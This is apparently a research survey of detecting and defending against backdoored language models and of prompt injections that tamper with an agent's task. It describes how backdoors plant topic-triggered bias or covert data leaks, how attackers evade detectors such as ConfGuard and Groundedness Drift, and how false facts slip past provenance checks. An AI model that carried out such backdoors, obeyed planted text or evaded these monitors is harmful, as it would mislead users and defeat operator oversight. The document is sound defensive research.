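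A trained probe takes little compute to run. In TaskTracker's original setup, the model reads the request and the full text an extra time but writes nothing. On Mistral 7B, the linear probe worked just as well without the prompt that TaskTracker adds, so it could reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this kind of reuse as central to proposals for low-compute misuse monitors. A judge model takes about a second per item, so an operator can use a probe as a first filter and send only suspicious items to the judge.

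The evidence on long inputs is mixed. TaskTracker's private test set included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, but the overall score doesn't isolate the effect of length. For some models, long injected passages produced a weaker signal than short ones. In LLMail-Inject, successful teams needed an average of 129 attempts to beat TaskTracker when the assistant read ten emails, compared with 224 when it read two. Teams also needed fewer attempts to beat the other detectors with ten emails, so the assistant itself may have been easier to hijack when it read more text.

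Long agent sessions add another difficulty because an agent may act on an injection it read several steps earlier. Dong and colleagues' labels cover only the latest tool output, so they mark such a turn as negative, and a probe trained on them isn't trained to flag it.

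## Backdoored models, where the substitution is trained into the weights

Suppose a company downloads a mail assistant that a stranger has fine-tuned (trained further from an existing model) and published online. It summarises mail well, except that it plays down complaints about one supplier. Whoever trained the model taught it to do this, rather than planting an instruction in the inbox, and any email about that supplier triggers it.

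Most of the checks covered so far look for a conflict between the user's request and some other text, but with a backdoored model there may be no such text. If the model slants a summary, the output passes an intent check because it is still the summary the user asked for. A scanner for planted instructions finds none, and a second run of the same model repeats the slant.

A masked re-run can mislead the operator when the trigger is in the user's request. MELON masks the request and raises an alarm if the model still makes the same tool call. But masking the request also removes the trigger, so the model doesn't repeat the attacker's call, and the call looks as if the request justified it. TaskTracker has a similar weakness because it subtracts the activation for the request, which removes much of the effect of any trigger in the request. Both methods are more likely to work when the trigger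 arrives in untrusted text.

### An ordinary topic as the trigger

Older backdoors usually respond to a rare word or an odd phrase, which a filter might remove. A topic used as a trigger is harder to filter because users raise it in their own words. Jun Yan and others introduced this kind of attack as Virtual Prompt Injection. The attacker trains the model on ordinary questions about a topic, with answers written as if each question had carried an extra instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. The model then behaves as though that instruction were always there. This is task tampering, because the answers are fluent and still address the question.

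*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) reports more than 1,000 tests of Virtual Prompt Injection and four other ways to train a bias into a model. In the scenario tested, the attacker builds and publishes the model, and so can slant any amount of the training data. The tests covered three topics (abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI) and mostly used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

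The clean model scored 0.13. Virtual Prompt Injection raised the score to between 0.45 and 0.53 for Biden and OpenAI, with slanted examples making up only 5% of the training data. For abortion, the score reached 0.25 when the training answers were purely slanted and 0.52 when a normal answer came before the slanted text. The model scored 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with or without the backdoor, so an operator who tested a downloaded model on a standard benchmark would see nothing wrong.

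Attempts to train a favourable slant seemed to fail, with no score below 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the clean model was already positive and that favourable answers were harder to train. The scale may also hide the effect because its lowest score covers everything from neutral to supportive, so a balanced answer and a very favourable one could both score close to 0.

### Removing the slant

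The study tested two defences for removing the bias, but did not measure how often either would alert an operator to a slanted answer. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers disturb this consistency. CleanGen replaces tokens to which a reference model assigns a much lower probability than the suspect model does.

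The table shows average results for negative slants from Virtual Prompt Injection. In each pair, the first result is for the version with purely slanted training answers, and the second is for the version that puts a normal answer before the slanted one.

| | Negativity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.13 | 46% |
| Backdoored, no defence | 0.37 / 0.48 | 46% / 46% |
| After CROW | 0.39 / 0.44 | 40% / 33% |
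| With CleanGen | 0.14 / 0.13 | 46% / 46% |

CROW made the model less accurate and left most of the slant in place. Its effect also varied widely. On abortion, it cut one score from 0.52 to 0.15, but on Biden, when all the training data was slanted, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

CleanGen brought the tone back to normal without reducing accuracy, although it had to keep two models in memory. The reference model in this test was the same Llama model before the backdoor was added, which is about the best reference an operator could have. Many published models are fine-tuned from a public one, so an operator can sometimes get the original, though it will lack any skills that the fine-tuning added. A normal negativity score is also weak evidence of normal content, because a polite answer that leaves out favourable facts would score normally too.

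### Agents that leak data while they work

A backdoor can also add a task alongside the user's. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In tests, all with invented users, the agents sent stored personal details to an outside server whenever a request contained certain everyday terms from a field such as live streaming or dementia care. They sent the details through normal-looking tool calls and still answered the question.

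The backdoor activated on more than 94% of triggered requests in every configuration, while scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. On general requests, it activated at most 1.2% of the time with a one-word trigger and at most 0.3% with longer ones. If an operator tested an agent backdoored with a two-word trigger on 1,000 general requests, it would leak about three times at most. The operator would have to watch the tool calls to notice, because Zhang and Pei found almost no sign of the leak in the visible replies.

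They also used a formula, rather than real conversations, to estimate how many of ten personal details an attacker could collect in five turns. The estimate was about 7.8 for a fully cooperative user, but only about 0.8 if the conversation had a 25% chance per turn of continuing in a usable way.

The two content filters in the study scanned the text returned by searches, but the stolen data was in the outgoing requests. Zhang and Pei recommend inspecting the arguments of those requests, restricting which servers an agent can contact, and separating the tools that read private memory from those that reach the network. They tested none of these measures. An intent check that reads the arguments might also help, since a question about streaming software gives the agent no reason to send anyone the user's personal details.

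### Runs of unusually confident tokens

The alarm that Yao and colleagues tested against planted text flagged low-confidence answers, whereas ConfGuard looks for text that the model produces with too much confidence.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from how often the attacker's target text appears in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through the data three times, it trains on the target 10,000 × 0.10 × 3 = 3,000 times, but on each clean answer only three times. The model nearly memorizes the target, and when the trigger appears, it gives each token of that text a probability close to 1. *ConfGuard* calls this pattern "sequence lock". In ordinary text, the top probability falls at branch points, where several words could come next.

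ConfGuard checks the model's top probability at every token and keeps a count:

1. If the probability is above 0.99, the count goes up by one.
2. If it is lower, the count returns to zero.
3. If the count passes ten, ConfGuard stops the output and raises an alarm.

This takes almost no extra time. The average answer took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it.

The tests covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence pattern and three writing styles. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, it includes a detector that flags an answer if CleanGen changes its meaning substantially.

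| Dataset | ConfGuard recall | ConfGuard false positives | CleanGen recall | CleanGen false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 99.4% | 1.7% | 94.5% | 16.3% |
| Common-sense quiz | 97.0% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Chat conversations | 99.3% | 5.3% | 71.0% | 2.4% |

The chat conversations are the best guide to false positives, because correct answers in the other two datasets were a short sentence naming an option, which leaves little room for a long confident run. ConfGuard flagged 3.8% to 6.0% of clean chat answers, depending on the model. The rate could be higher in ordinary use, since the tests stopped every output after 50 tokens. A longer answer has more chances to include a confident run, for example when the model quotes a document or writes standard code.

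ConfGuard depends on a fixed target string. Every backdoor tested produced one of three set texts: a recommendation for a web page, hidden web-page code or a system command. The researchers counted an attacked output as a positive only if it contained the whole target. On the common-sense quiz, recall fell when the attacker poisoned less of the training data, probably because the model saw the target less often.

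A task that can be worded in many ways would probably go unnoticed. Suppose that in a slanted answer about a politician, every fifth token is a choice among several words, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.6. The count never gets past four, so ConfGuard raises no alarm. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival defence, likewise argues that ConfGuard and similar detectors don't generalise to misinformation and other payloads defined by their meaning.

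### Asking the model for its reasons

A monitor can also ask the model to justify its answer. Chain-of-Scrutiny, an earlier method, checks whether the model's reasoning supports the answer. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) checks whether the explanation is based on the input.

Suppose a film review says that the plot drags and the ending makes no sense. A trigger makes the model label the review positive, and the model's explanation describes "a warm film with superb acting". Chain-of-Scrutiny detects no conflict because the explanation supports the label, even though nothing in the explanation comes from the review.

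Liu and Zou measure this with a score called Groundedness Drift:

D = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity).

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity measures how closely the explanation's vocabulary matches that of the most similar clause in the input. In the example, both are 0, so D is 1. If the model had called the review negative because "the plot drags", D would be 0. The operator computes D for 256 clean inputs and sets a threshold for each label so that about 5% of the clean inputs exceed it. Any later input with D above the threshold goes to a reviewer.

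The tests covered 40 combinations of two 7-billion-parameter models, five classification tasks and four kinds of trigger. Without a check, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time. With Groundedness Drift as the check, at most 2% of triggered inputs produced that label undetected in 37 of the 40 combinations. The worst result was 50.3%, on Qwen2.5 with a trigger that blended into news articles. The same attack on Mistral got through 1.0% of the time. The false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%.

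Chain-of-Scrutiny did far worse. With false positives limited to 5%, it missed more than 88% of triggered inputs in 36 of the 40 combinations. In one case, it blocked nothing despite an AUROC of 0.924, probably because many scores were tied at the threshold. The method was designed for general language models without much calibration data, and Liu and Zou adapted it for classifiers, so this comparison may understate how well it works elsewhere.

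The tests used a fixed set of labels, although neither method searches for a fixed string. Groundedness Drift also needs an input that the explanation should be based on. It might catch a freely worded substitute that ignores the user's document, but if the user asked a general question, it would have little to compare a slanted answer with. It could also miss a mail summary that omits the Friday deadline, because every word in the summary might come from the mail.

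An attacker who controls the training can also teach the model to write explanations that use words from the input. When Liu and Zou tried this on news articles, the AUROC of Groundedness Drift fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing overall. They then added a second check, in which the model quotes its evidence and classifies the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article. The check looks for contradictions. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46% to 63% of attacks still went undetected at a 10% false-positive rate. The check relies on the backdoored model to classify its own evidence, and a quote may contain the trigger.

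### Comparing an answer with trusted behaviour

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether an answer depends on the same parts of the model as answers the operator already trusts. The test doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. The operator needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples, but not the training data.

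The method first makes many slightly altered copies of the model, staying close to the original weights. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new answer. The loss is high when a copy considers an answer unlikely. The score is

score = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on the new answer),

where each correlation runs across the altered copies. A low score means that no trusted behaviour explains the answer well. Here is an invented case with four copies and one trusted example:

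| Altered copy | Trusted example | Ordinary answer | Backdoored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The ordinary answer's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's, with a correlation of 0.998. The correlation for the backdoored answer is 0.

Ordinary answers draw on many of the same skills, so a change that harms one kind of answer tends to harm others. A backdoor therefore can't rely heavily on the weights behind those skills without hurting the model's normal performance, which someone might notice. The researchers support this reasoning with a mathematical argument and a test on a toy model.

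The method was compared with four detectors that learn what normal activations look like and flag outliers. The table gives AUROC figures for Gemma 2 2B.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, early in training | 0.999 | 0.544–0.834 |
| The same tag, later in training | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
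| A backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

The biography trigger most resembles an ordinary topic, because the model has to infer the user's job. Three of the four activation-based detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.581 on it, close to chance. Functional attribution also worked on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992 for the fixed tag.

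Functional attribution can score any output, but these figures are weaker evidence about freely worded output than they seem. The tag and biography backdoors made the model give the same three-word hostile reply every time, so a simple text search for that reply would have detected them perfectly. More encouragingly, in a separate experiment with models that follow different answering rules for different characters, the method separated answers by rule as well as by wording. But a slanted answer about a politician shares most of its grammar, facts and style with an honest one, so its loss might still follow that of the trusted examples. None of these studies tested this.

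The trusted examples also have to be free of the backdoor's effects. If they include slanted answers, the method will tend to treat the slant as normal, although it tolerated small amounts of contamination in tests. It might raise false alarms on unusual but honest requests, since on image models it also flagged unfamiliar kinds of images.

Functional attribution takes much more computation than reading activations once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector with a low threshold first, then running their method only on what it flags. This saves time, but the first stage could easily miss a backdoor like the biography one.

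### Looking for a backdoor before deployment

An operator can also inspect the model itself before anyone uses it. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, focused on this (final report: *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The AUROC figures from these tests are for classifying whole models, so they aren't comparable with the figures for classifying single answers.

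Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, which makes it fast. It worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computation than weight analysis, but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

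Good results often failed to generalise because detectors overfitted to the models in a particular round and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams improved results on the test models, but not consistently on a further set that the organisers had held back. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved much like planted triggers. These shortcuts are real weaknesses, but finding one does not necessarily mean that someone has tampered with the model.

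Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are unworkable for today's largest language models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or conversational context. Trigger inversion is especially hard to use against topic-triggered slant. Users can raise a topic in countless ways, and without a fixed output to look for, there is no clear test of whether the search has succeeded.

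Backdoors that work only some of the time can also be harder to find. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

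The programme covered models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents only partly or not at all. The teams could often weaken a known backdoor, but they could not guarantee that the cleaned model had no hidden behaviour left. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a model came from and continuing to monitor it after deployment.

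## Injected goals that stay inside the user's task

An item bought on an online marketplace arrives damaged. The marketplace asks an agent to settle the dispute and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which shows $899.99. The buyer has written in the dispute evidence that the refund is $1,074.99. A hijacked agent resolves the dispute and pays the right buyer with the right tool, but overpays by $175.

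Zhang and colleagues at Amazon use this case in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark made up entirely of task tampering. An intent check is unlikely to flag the error, because the user did ask for the dispute to be resolved. A tool filter has to leave the refund tool available. To catch the error, a monitor needs information showing that the buyer doesn't get to decide the amount.

### Authority instead of wording

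The buyer doesn't have to give the agent an order. A false statement about the refund policy, or about what the order record means, can lead to the same payment. Meanwhile, honest text often contains instructions that the agent needs, such as the items on a to-do list. The Amazon researchers therefore define an injection by who wrote the text and what that person may decide. Outside text is an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. Their cases meet three conditions:

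1. The attacker controls text that the agent encounters during the user's task, and writes it using only invention and what someone in that role would know.
2. The user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it and that the agent can consult. The attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the text would cause a harm that the researchers specified beforehand.

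The second condition distinguishes this definition from Siu and colleagues'. Paying $1,074.99 resolves the dispute and so serves the user's objective, which could be enough to pass their test. It fails under this definition because, under the user's request, the order record decides the outcome.

The same condition limits what the definition covers. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, the buyer would be the proper source, and a false answer would be misinformation. Real requests rarely spell out who decides what. The researchers accept that an attack can still be an injection when the request leaves this open, but they excluded such cases from the benchmark. Even with the boundary written down, this condition was the hardest to judge. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed on it 84.7% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the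 other two conditions.

### Ninety cases and six false beliefs

The final benchmark has 90 cases set in an office, an open-source software project and a marketplace. The attacker is always an ordinary participant, such as a vendor, a code contributor or a buyer, who plants the text once without knowing the user's exact request. In 52 cases the harm is a wrong structured value, such as an amount or access level, and in the other 38 it is in text the agent writes, such as an email or note.

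Sometimes the attacker wants the agent to reach a wrong conclusion rather than report a wrong number. In one dispute over a $2,799.99 camera, the listing advertised 20 frames per second and the buyer measured 8.2. Platform policy treats such measurements as objective evidence, so the agent should approve the refund, but the seller planted text to get it denied. Across 12 versions of the attack and five models, the agent wrongly denied the refund in 8 of 60 runs.

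For each case, the researchers kept the harm fixed and varied the false belief meant to cause it. This gave 1,343 attacks that each aimed at a single belief, plus one per case that combined several. They ran the attacks on GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and two Claude models (Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5), none of which is still a leading model. The last column of the table shows the results with DRIFT's isolator removing suspicious text.

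| Target of the attack | What the agent would wrongly believe in the refund case | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Its job is to pay $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Refunds include the repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
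| Reading of an observation | The $899.99 on record leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, most differences between targets are too small to be sure of. Only attacks on decision rules clearly succeeded more often than attacks on the objective, by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The differences were much clearer with removal, which nearly eliminated successful attacks on the objective. Success rates were 7.2 points higher for false readings and 9.7 points higher for false facts, and both intervals are well above zero.

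The isolator missed false readings and false facts more often because they look like data. For the two models whose runs the researchers examined in detail, it fully removed 78% to 85% of the texts aimed at the objective but only 26% to 34% of the false readings and false facts. The gap remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to be less conspicuous. Earlier benchmarks mostly contain attacks on the objective, so a detector can do well on them and still be weak against a buyer who misstates a fact.

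### What seven defences stopped

The table gives averages over the five models. Spotlighting marks tool outputs as external text, and Sandwich repeats the user's request after each one. Progent has a model write rules for which tools and arguments the task may use.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
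| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

DRIFT's plan and checklist added nothing to the isolator's protection and lowered clean task completion by nine points. Progent's rules also lowered it a lot and barely reduced attacks. In the logs for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents proposed 173 tampered calls with these two defences in place, and the defences blocked 11, all through checks on the arguments. Checking the choice of tool didn't help because the attacker needed the same tool as the user.

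CaMeL goes further than checking tools by recording where each value came from and letting a call proceed only if important arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, come from trusted fields. This held the success rate of every kind of attack to 1.5% or less. But the agent finished only 13.3% of its tasks, and in the marketplace environment it completed only 5.8% of clean tasks. The attack rate is low partly because the agent rarely got as far as issuing a refund.

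The Amazon researchers adapted all these systems to a single agent and wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so the original versions might do better. They also ran each case only once per model and defence. Neither limitation is likely to explain why checks on tools did nothing, because the attacks work in a way that such checks don't catch.

An operator can't count on the agent to report planted text either. When the models resisted the text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it manipulative 43% of the time and GLM-5 did so 18% of the time. In many other runs (43% for Claude and 62% for GLM-5), the agent avoided the harm without mentioning the text. Both models were best at recognising attacks on their objective and worst at recognising false facts or false readings, a weakness the isolator shares.

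### The argument that no policy can stop them all

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate actions. They build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions.

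As an example, they describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Nothing is wrong with the wording. What matters is whether the approval exists. Their informal argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the context, such as who requested it and who approved it.
2. An attacker can assert a false version of any such fact, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the assertion were true.
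3. When the agent must decide, it has no evidence that distinguishes the false assertion from a true one.
4. The agent can respond only to what it observes, so it has to treat the two cases alike.

An agent will therefore pay a fraudulent claim if it accepts the assertion, or refuse an honest one if it rejects the assertion.

An attacker can also exploit the agent's judgement. An email may say that an important client is about to leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today. The attacker claims that confirming is in the user's interest, without claiming that the user approved it. Confirming may be the right decision if the story is true, but the same reasoning leads the agent to do what the attacker wants if the story is invented.

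In the paper's formal version, the agent observes exactly the same thing in an honest case and an attack, and acts with probability p in both. Its error probability is p in the attack and 1 − p in the honest case. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. This is the total-variation limit on output monitors again, applied to everything the agent can see instead of the output, with a distance of zero.

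The theorem fixes the sum of the two error rates but not what the errors cost. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim loses $2,000 and delaying an honest one costs $20. If a share q of these identical-looking claims is fraudulent, refusing them all is cheaper when 2,000q exceeds 20(1 − q), which is when q is above about 1%. An operator who knows roughly what each error costs can therefore choose a sensible policy, although it will sometimes be wrong.

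### One changed clause

To show that existing detectors miss this kind of attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which claimed in one version that the user's assistant already had authority to reply and in the other was neutral, such as a statement that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained typical injection language.

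Meta's injection classifiers Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 performed close to chance when they had only the email to tell the versions apart. Their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, respectively.

The result is strong evidence against filters that read only the incoming email, but it doesn't rule out better monitors. The classifiers weren't given the user's request, which determines whether a reply is right or wrong. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't reply to either version of the email, so an intent check could flag a reply without deciding which version contained the false claim.

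The researchers' test of two agents supports this reading. When the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails containing a false claim of authority and to 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four points, so most of the unauthorised replies came from the model's failure to stay within the user's request. SecAlign-70B, the same model with extra training against injections, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The researchers suggest that its training may have targeted obvious injection patterns or been based on a simpler kind of threat.

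### Whether the agent really can't check

The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise, that the agent has nothing to check the assertion against. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair of cases exists in every deployment, and they note that additional verification can remove the ambiguity. The agent might check a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, consult a company record or ask the user.

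The impossibility argument's premise is false in the refund dispute, because the agent can open the order record and read $899.99. The same is true of all 90 Amazon cases, since each must include a basis for the right decision that the agent can consult. The successful attacks there are therefore not examples of the impossibility argument. The models had access to the evidence but went with the planted text in 11% to 23% of attacked runs. Better models or better monitors could prevent these failures.

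The agent can settle the travel refund case if the department head's approvals are in a system it can search, but not if the head gives them only in conversation.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for a general assistant with access to all of someone's work. In one of their experiments, an automated attacker with up to 15 tries in each of three attempts got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by making it look as if the user had already agreed. But a refund agent makes only a few kinds of consequential decision, and its operator can list them and identify the record that settles each one. The argument is most convincing for an agent that has to act alone on matters that no available record covers.

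### Tracing each value to its source

If the refund amount is supposed to come from the order record, a monitor can check whether the amount in the call came from there. Several systems from 2026 use this principle, but they differ in who decides which sources are acceptable and how detailed the checks are.

ARGUS keeps a graph of how the request, the tool outputs and the agent's actions influence one another. When new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous, depending partly on whether earlier evidence supports it. Before the agent takes an action that changes anything, a second model traces each of the action's arguments back to the passages it is based on. If an argument rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value. It also checks the action against limits taken from the user's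 request. The agent can use an amount that doesn't appear word for word, such as the sum of a monthly charge and a late fee.

*ARGUS* reports that its defense cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8% on a benchmark of 320 attacks designed to fit the user's task. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. With the defense, it completed 87.5% of clean tasks, down from 92.5%, and used 1.24 times as many tokens. ARGUS blocked at least one action in 7.5% of clean tasks. Its protection depends mainly on the first model's labels, since attack success rose to 25.0% when the developers treated every tool output as benign.

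In the Amazon results, ARGUS cut attack success by only about 40%, compared with 87% in its developers' own test, and clean completion fell by 16 points. Adapting ARGUS to a different agent may partly explain the weaker results. The attacks may also have been harder to label, because a buyer's false statement about an order looks much like the other evidence in a dispute.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which decides which sources are acceptable before the agent reads anything. A planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and specifies where each security-critical value may come from. In the paper's example, a user wants a flight and a hotel, so the flight number must come from the flight search. A compromised hotel listing recommends a different flight, and the agent tries to book it. AuthGraph blocks the booking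 because that flight number isn't in the flight search results, even though the agent used the right tool at the right point in the task.

With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, it reduced attack success from 39% to 2%, and the agent completed 51% of tasks. The Amazon researchers did not test AuthGraph, but the same approach should catch the false refund if the planner requires the amount to come from the order lookup. But a rule that names only a tool may be too coarse for other decisions. In the camera dispute, for example, one lookup returns both the contested amount and statements written by the buyer and seller.

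*ROPE* (2026) and *CapLite* (2026) both try to keep models out of the decision. In *ROPE*, a fixed program checks each sensitive value against a list of accepted origins before the agent changes anything. *CapLite* derives its rules directly from the tool descriptions. *CapLite* also lists half a dozen other recent systems that trace sensitive values to trusted sources.

### The right source and the wrong value

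A trusted source can contain many values that the user didn't ask for. Suppose a user wants a summary sent to a manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is genuine, so a check on the source alone will accept the address.

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built 50 cases like this. A check on sources let all 50 wrong values through. A simplified version of CaMeL's check, which required every value to appear word for word in the request, stopped them all but rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks, because users had written things like "my manager" instead of an address. The researchers' own system, IntentFlow, looks up such phrases in a directory and compares the result with the value in the call. It stopped all 50 wrong values and rejected none of the legitimate tasks.

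These results show how well the comparison can work when its information is correct. The researchers wrote the directory by hand and supplied correct descriptions of what each user wanted. A real system would have to work out both for itself and would make mistakes.

IntentFlow also does little to stop attacks on what the agent writes. In a larger set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded, and all 24 changed the content of an email, a calendar entry or a file. Only 32 of the 200 targeted such content or similar fields, so three quarters of those succeeded. An agent has to compose an email from what it has read, and there is usually no single correct text to compare it with. Checking recipients and amounts would not be enough for the 38 Amazon cases in which the harm is in the wording.

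### Asking the user, or saying in advance who decides

When the agent can't confirm a value from any record, it can ask the user. Ameur and colleagues tested this on 30 legitimate requests involving web addresses, many of which IntentFlow couldn't resolve. Fourteen of the 30 tasks succeeded when IntentFlow blocked whatever it couldn't resolve, and 28 succeeded when it asked the user instead. No attack succeeded in either setup, but the researchers assumed that the user always answers correctly.

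People don't, as Yan's participants showed when they approved nearly half of the unrequested actions referred to them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) builds such mistakes into its simulations. Its reviewer spots a bad call with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of legitimate calls per task that the reviewer has to approve, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests for approval in the same session. With L = 1 and k = 5, the reviewer catches about 44% of bad calls. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how quickly frequent questions could erode the benefit of asking.

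The same simulation also illustrates how tampering can avoid review. It rates severity by tool, with 3 for writing a file and 8 or more for actions such as running a command. Its basic setup asks a person only about calls rated 8 or higher, and a file with a false conclusion gets the same 3 as any other file. The operator can lower the threshold once the agent has read untrusted text, but then the reviewer has many more ordinary calls to approve. For the refund, a useful approval prompt would show both amounts and where each came from. If it only asked whether to issue a refund of $1,074.99, the user would have to remember the right figure.

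Operators can also specify in advance which sources outrank others. The Amazon researchers did this with a few lines in the system prompt, for example ranking platform records above the claims of buyers and sellers. A general version lowered average attack success from 17.0% to 12.8%, and a version written for each environment lowered it to 8.9%. With either version, agents completed at least 99% of clean tasks. The researchers warn that these results may overstate the benefit, because the prompts state the principles they used to build the cases. Even so, the lines are easy to add, and most businesses already know which of their records take precedence.

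Stating limits also helped in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. They gave agents email threads in which a colleague made one authorised request and one that needed the user's approval. GPT-5.4 carried out the unapproved request in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

### Who may say what about whom

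The authority definition excludes false statements by someone entitled to make them. For example, a buyer is entitled to describe the condition in which a parcel arrived, so a lie about it counts as misinformation. The marketplace loses just as much money as it would from an injection, but a monitor that checks authority will not flag the lie.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) draws this line between individual sentences. It studies agents that choose between software packages using descriptions written by the publishers. One publisher, using its own account and giving no instructions, falsely writes that a competitor's package is no longer under development, and the agent installs the publisher's package instead. Across 13 models, the false claim worked in 50.7% of decisions, and rates for individual models ranged from zero to 87.5%.

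Finding out whether development has really stopped may be impossible for the agent. Finding out whether the publisher owns the package it is talking about takes a simple lookup. Louck and colleagues call this entitlement standing. A speaker has standing to make a claim about a subject if

- the speaker and the subject are the same, or
- the platform has given the speaker authority over that kind of claim, as it might for a recognised security team that reports vulnerabilities.

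A model extracts the claims from each description and can make mistakes, but applying the rule doesn't require checking whether a claim is true. In the refund dispute, the buyer would have standing to describe the damage but not to state the platform's refund policy.

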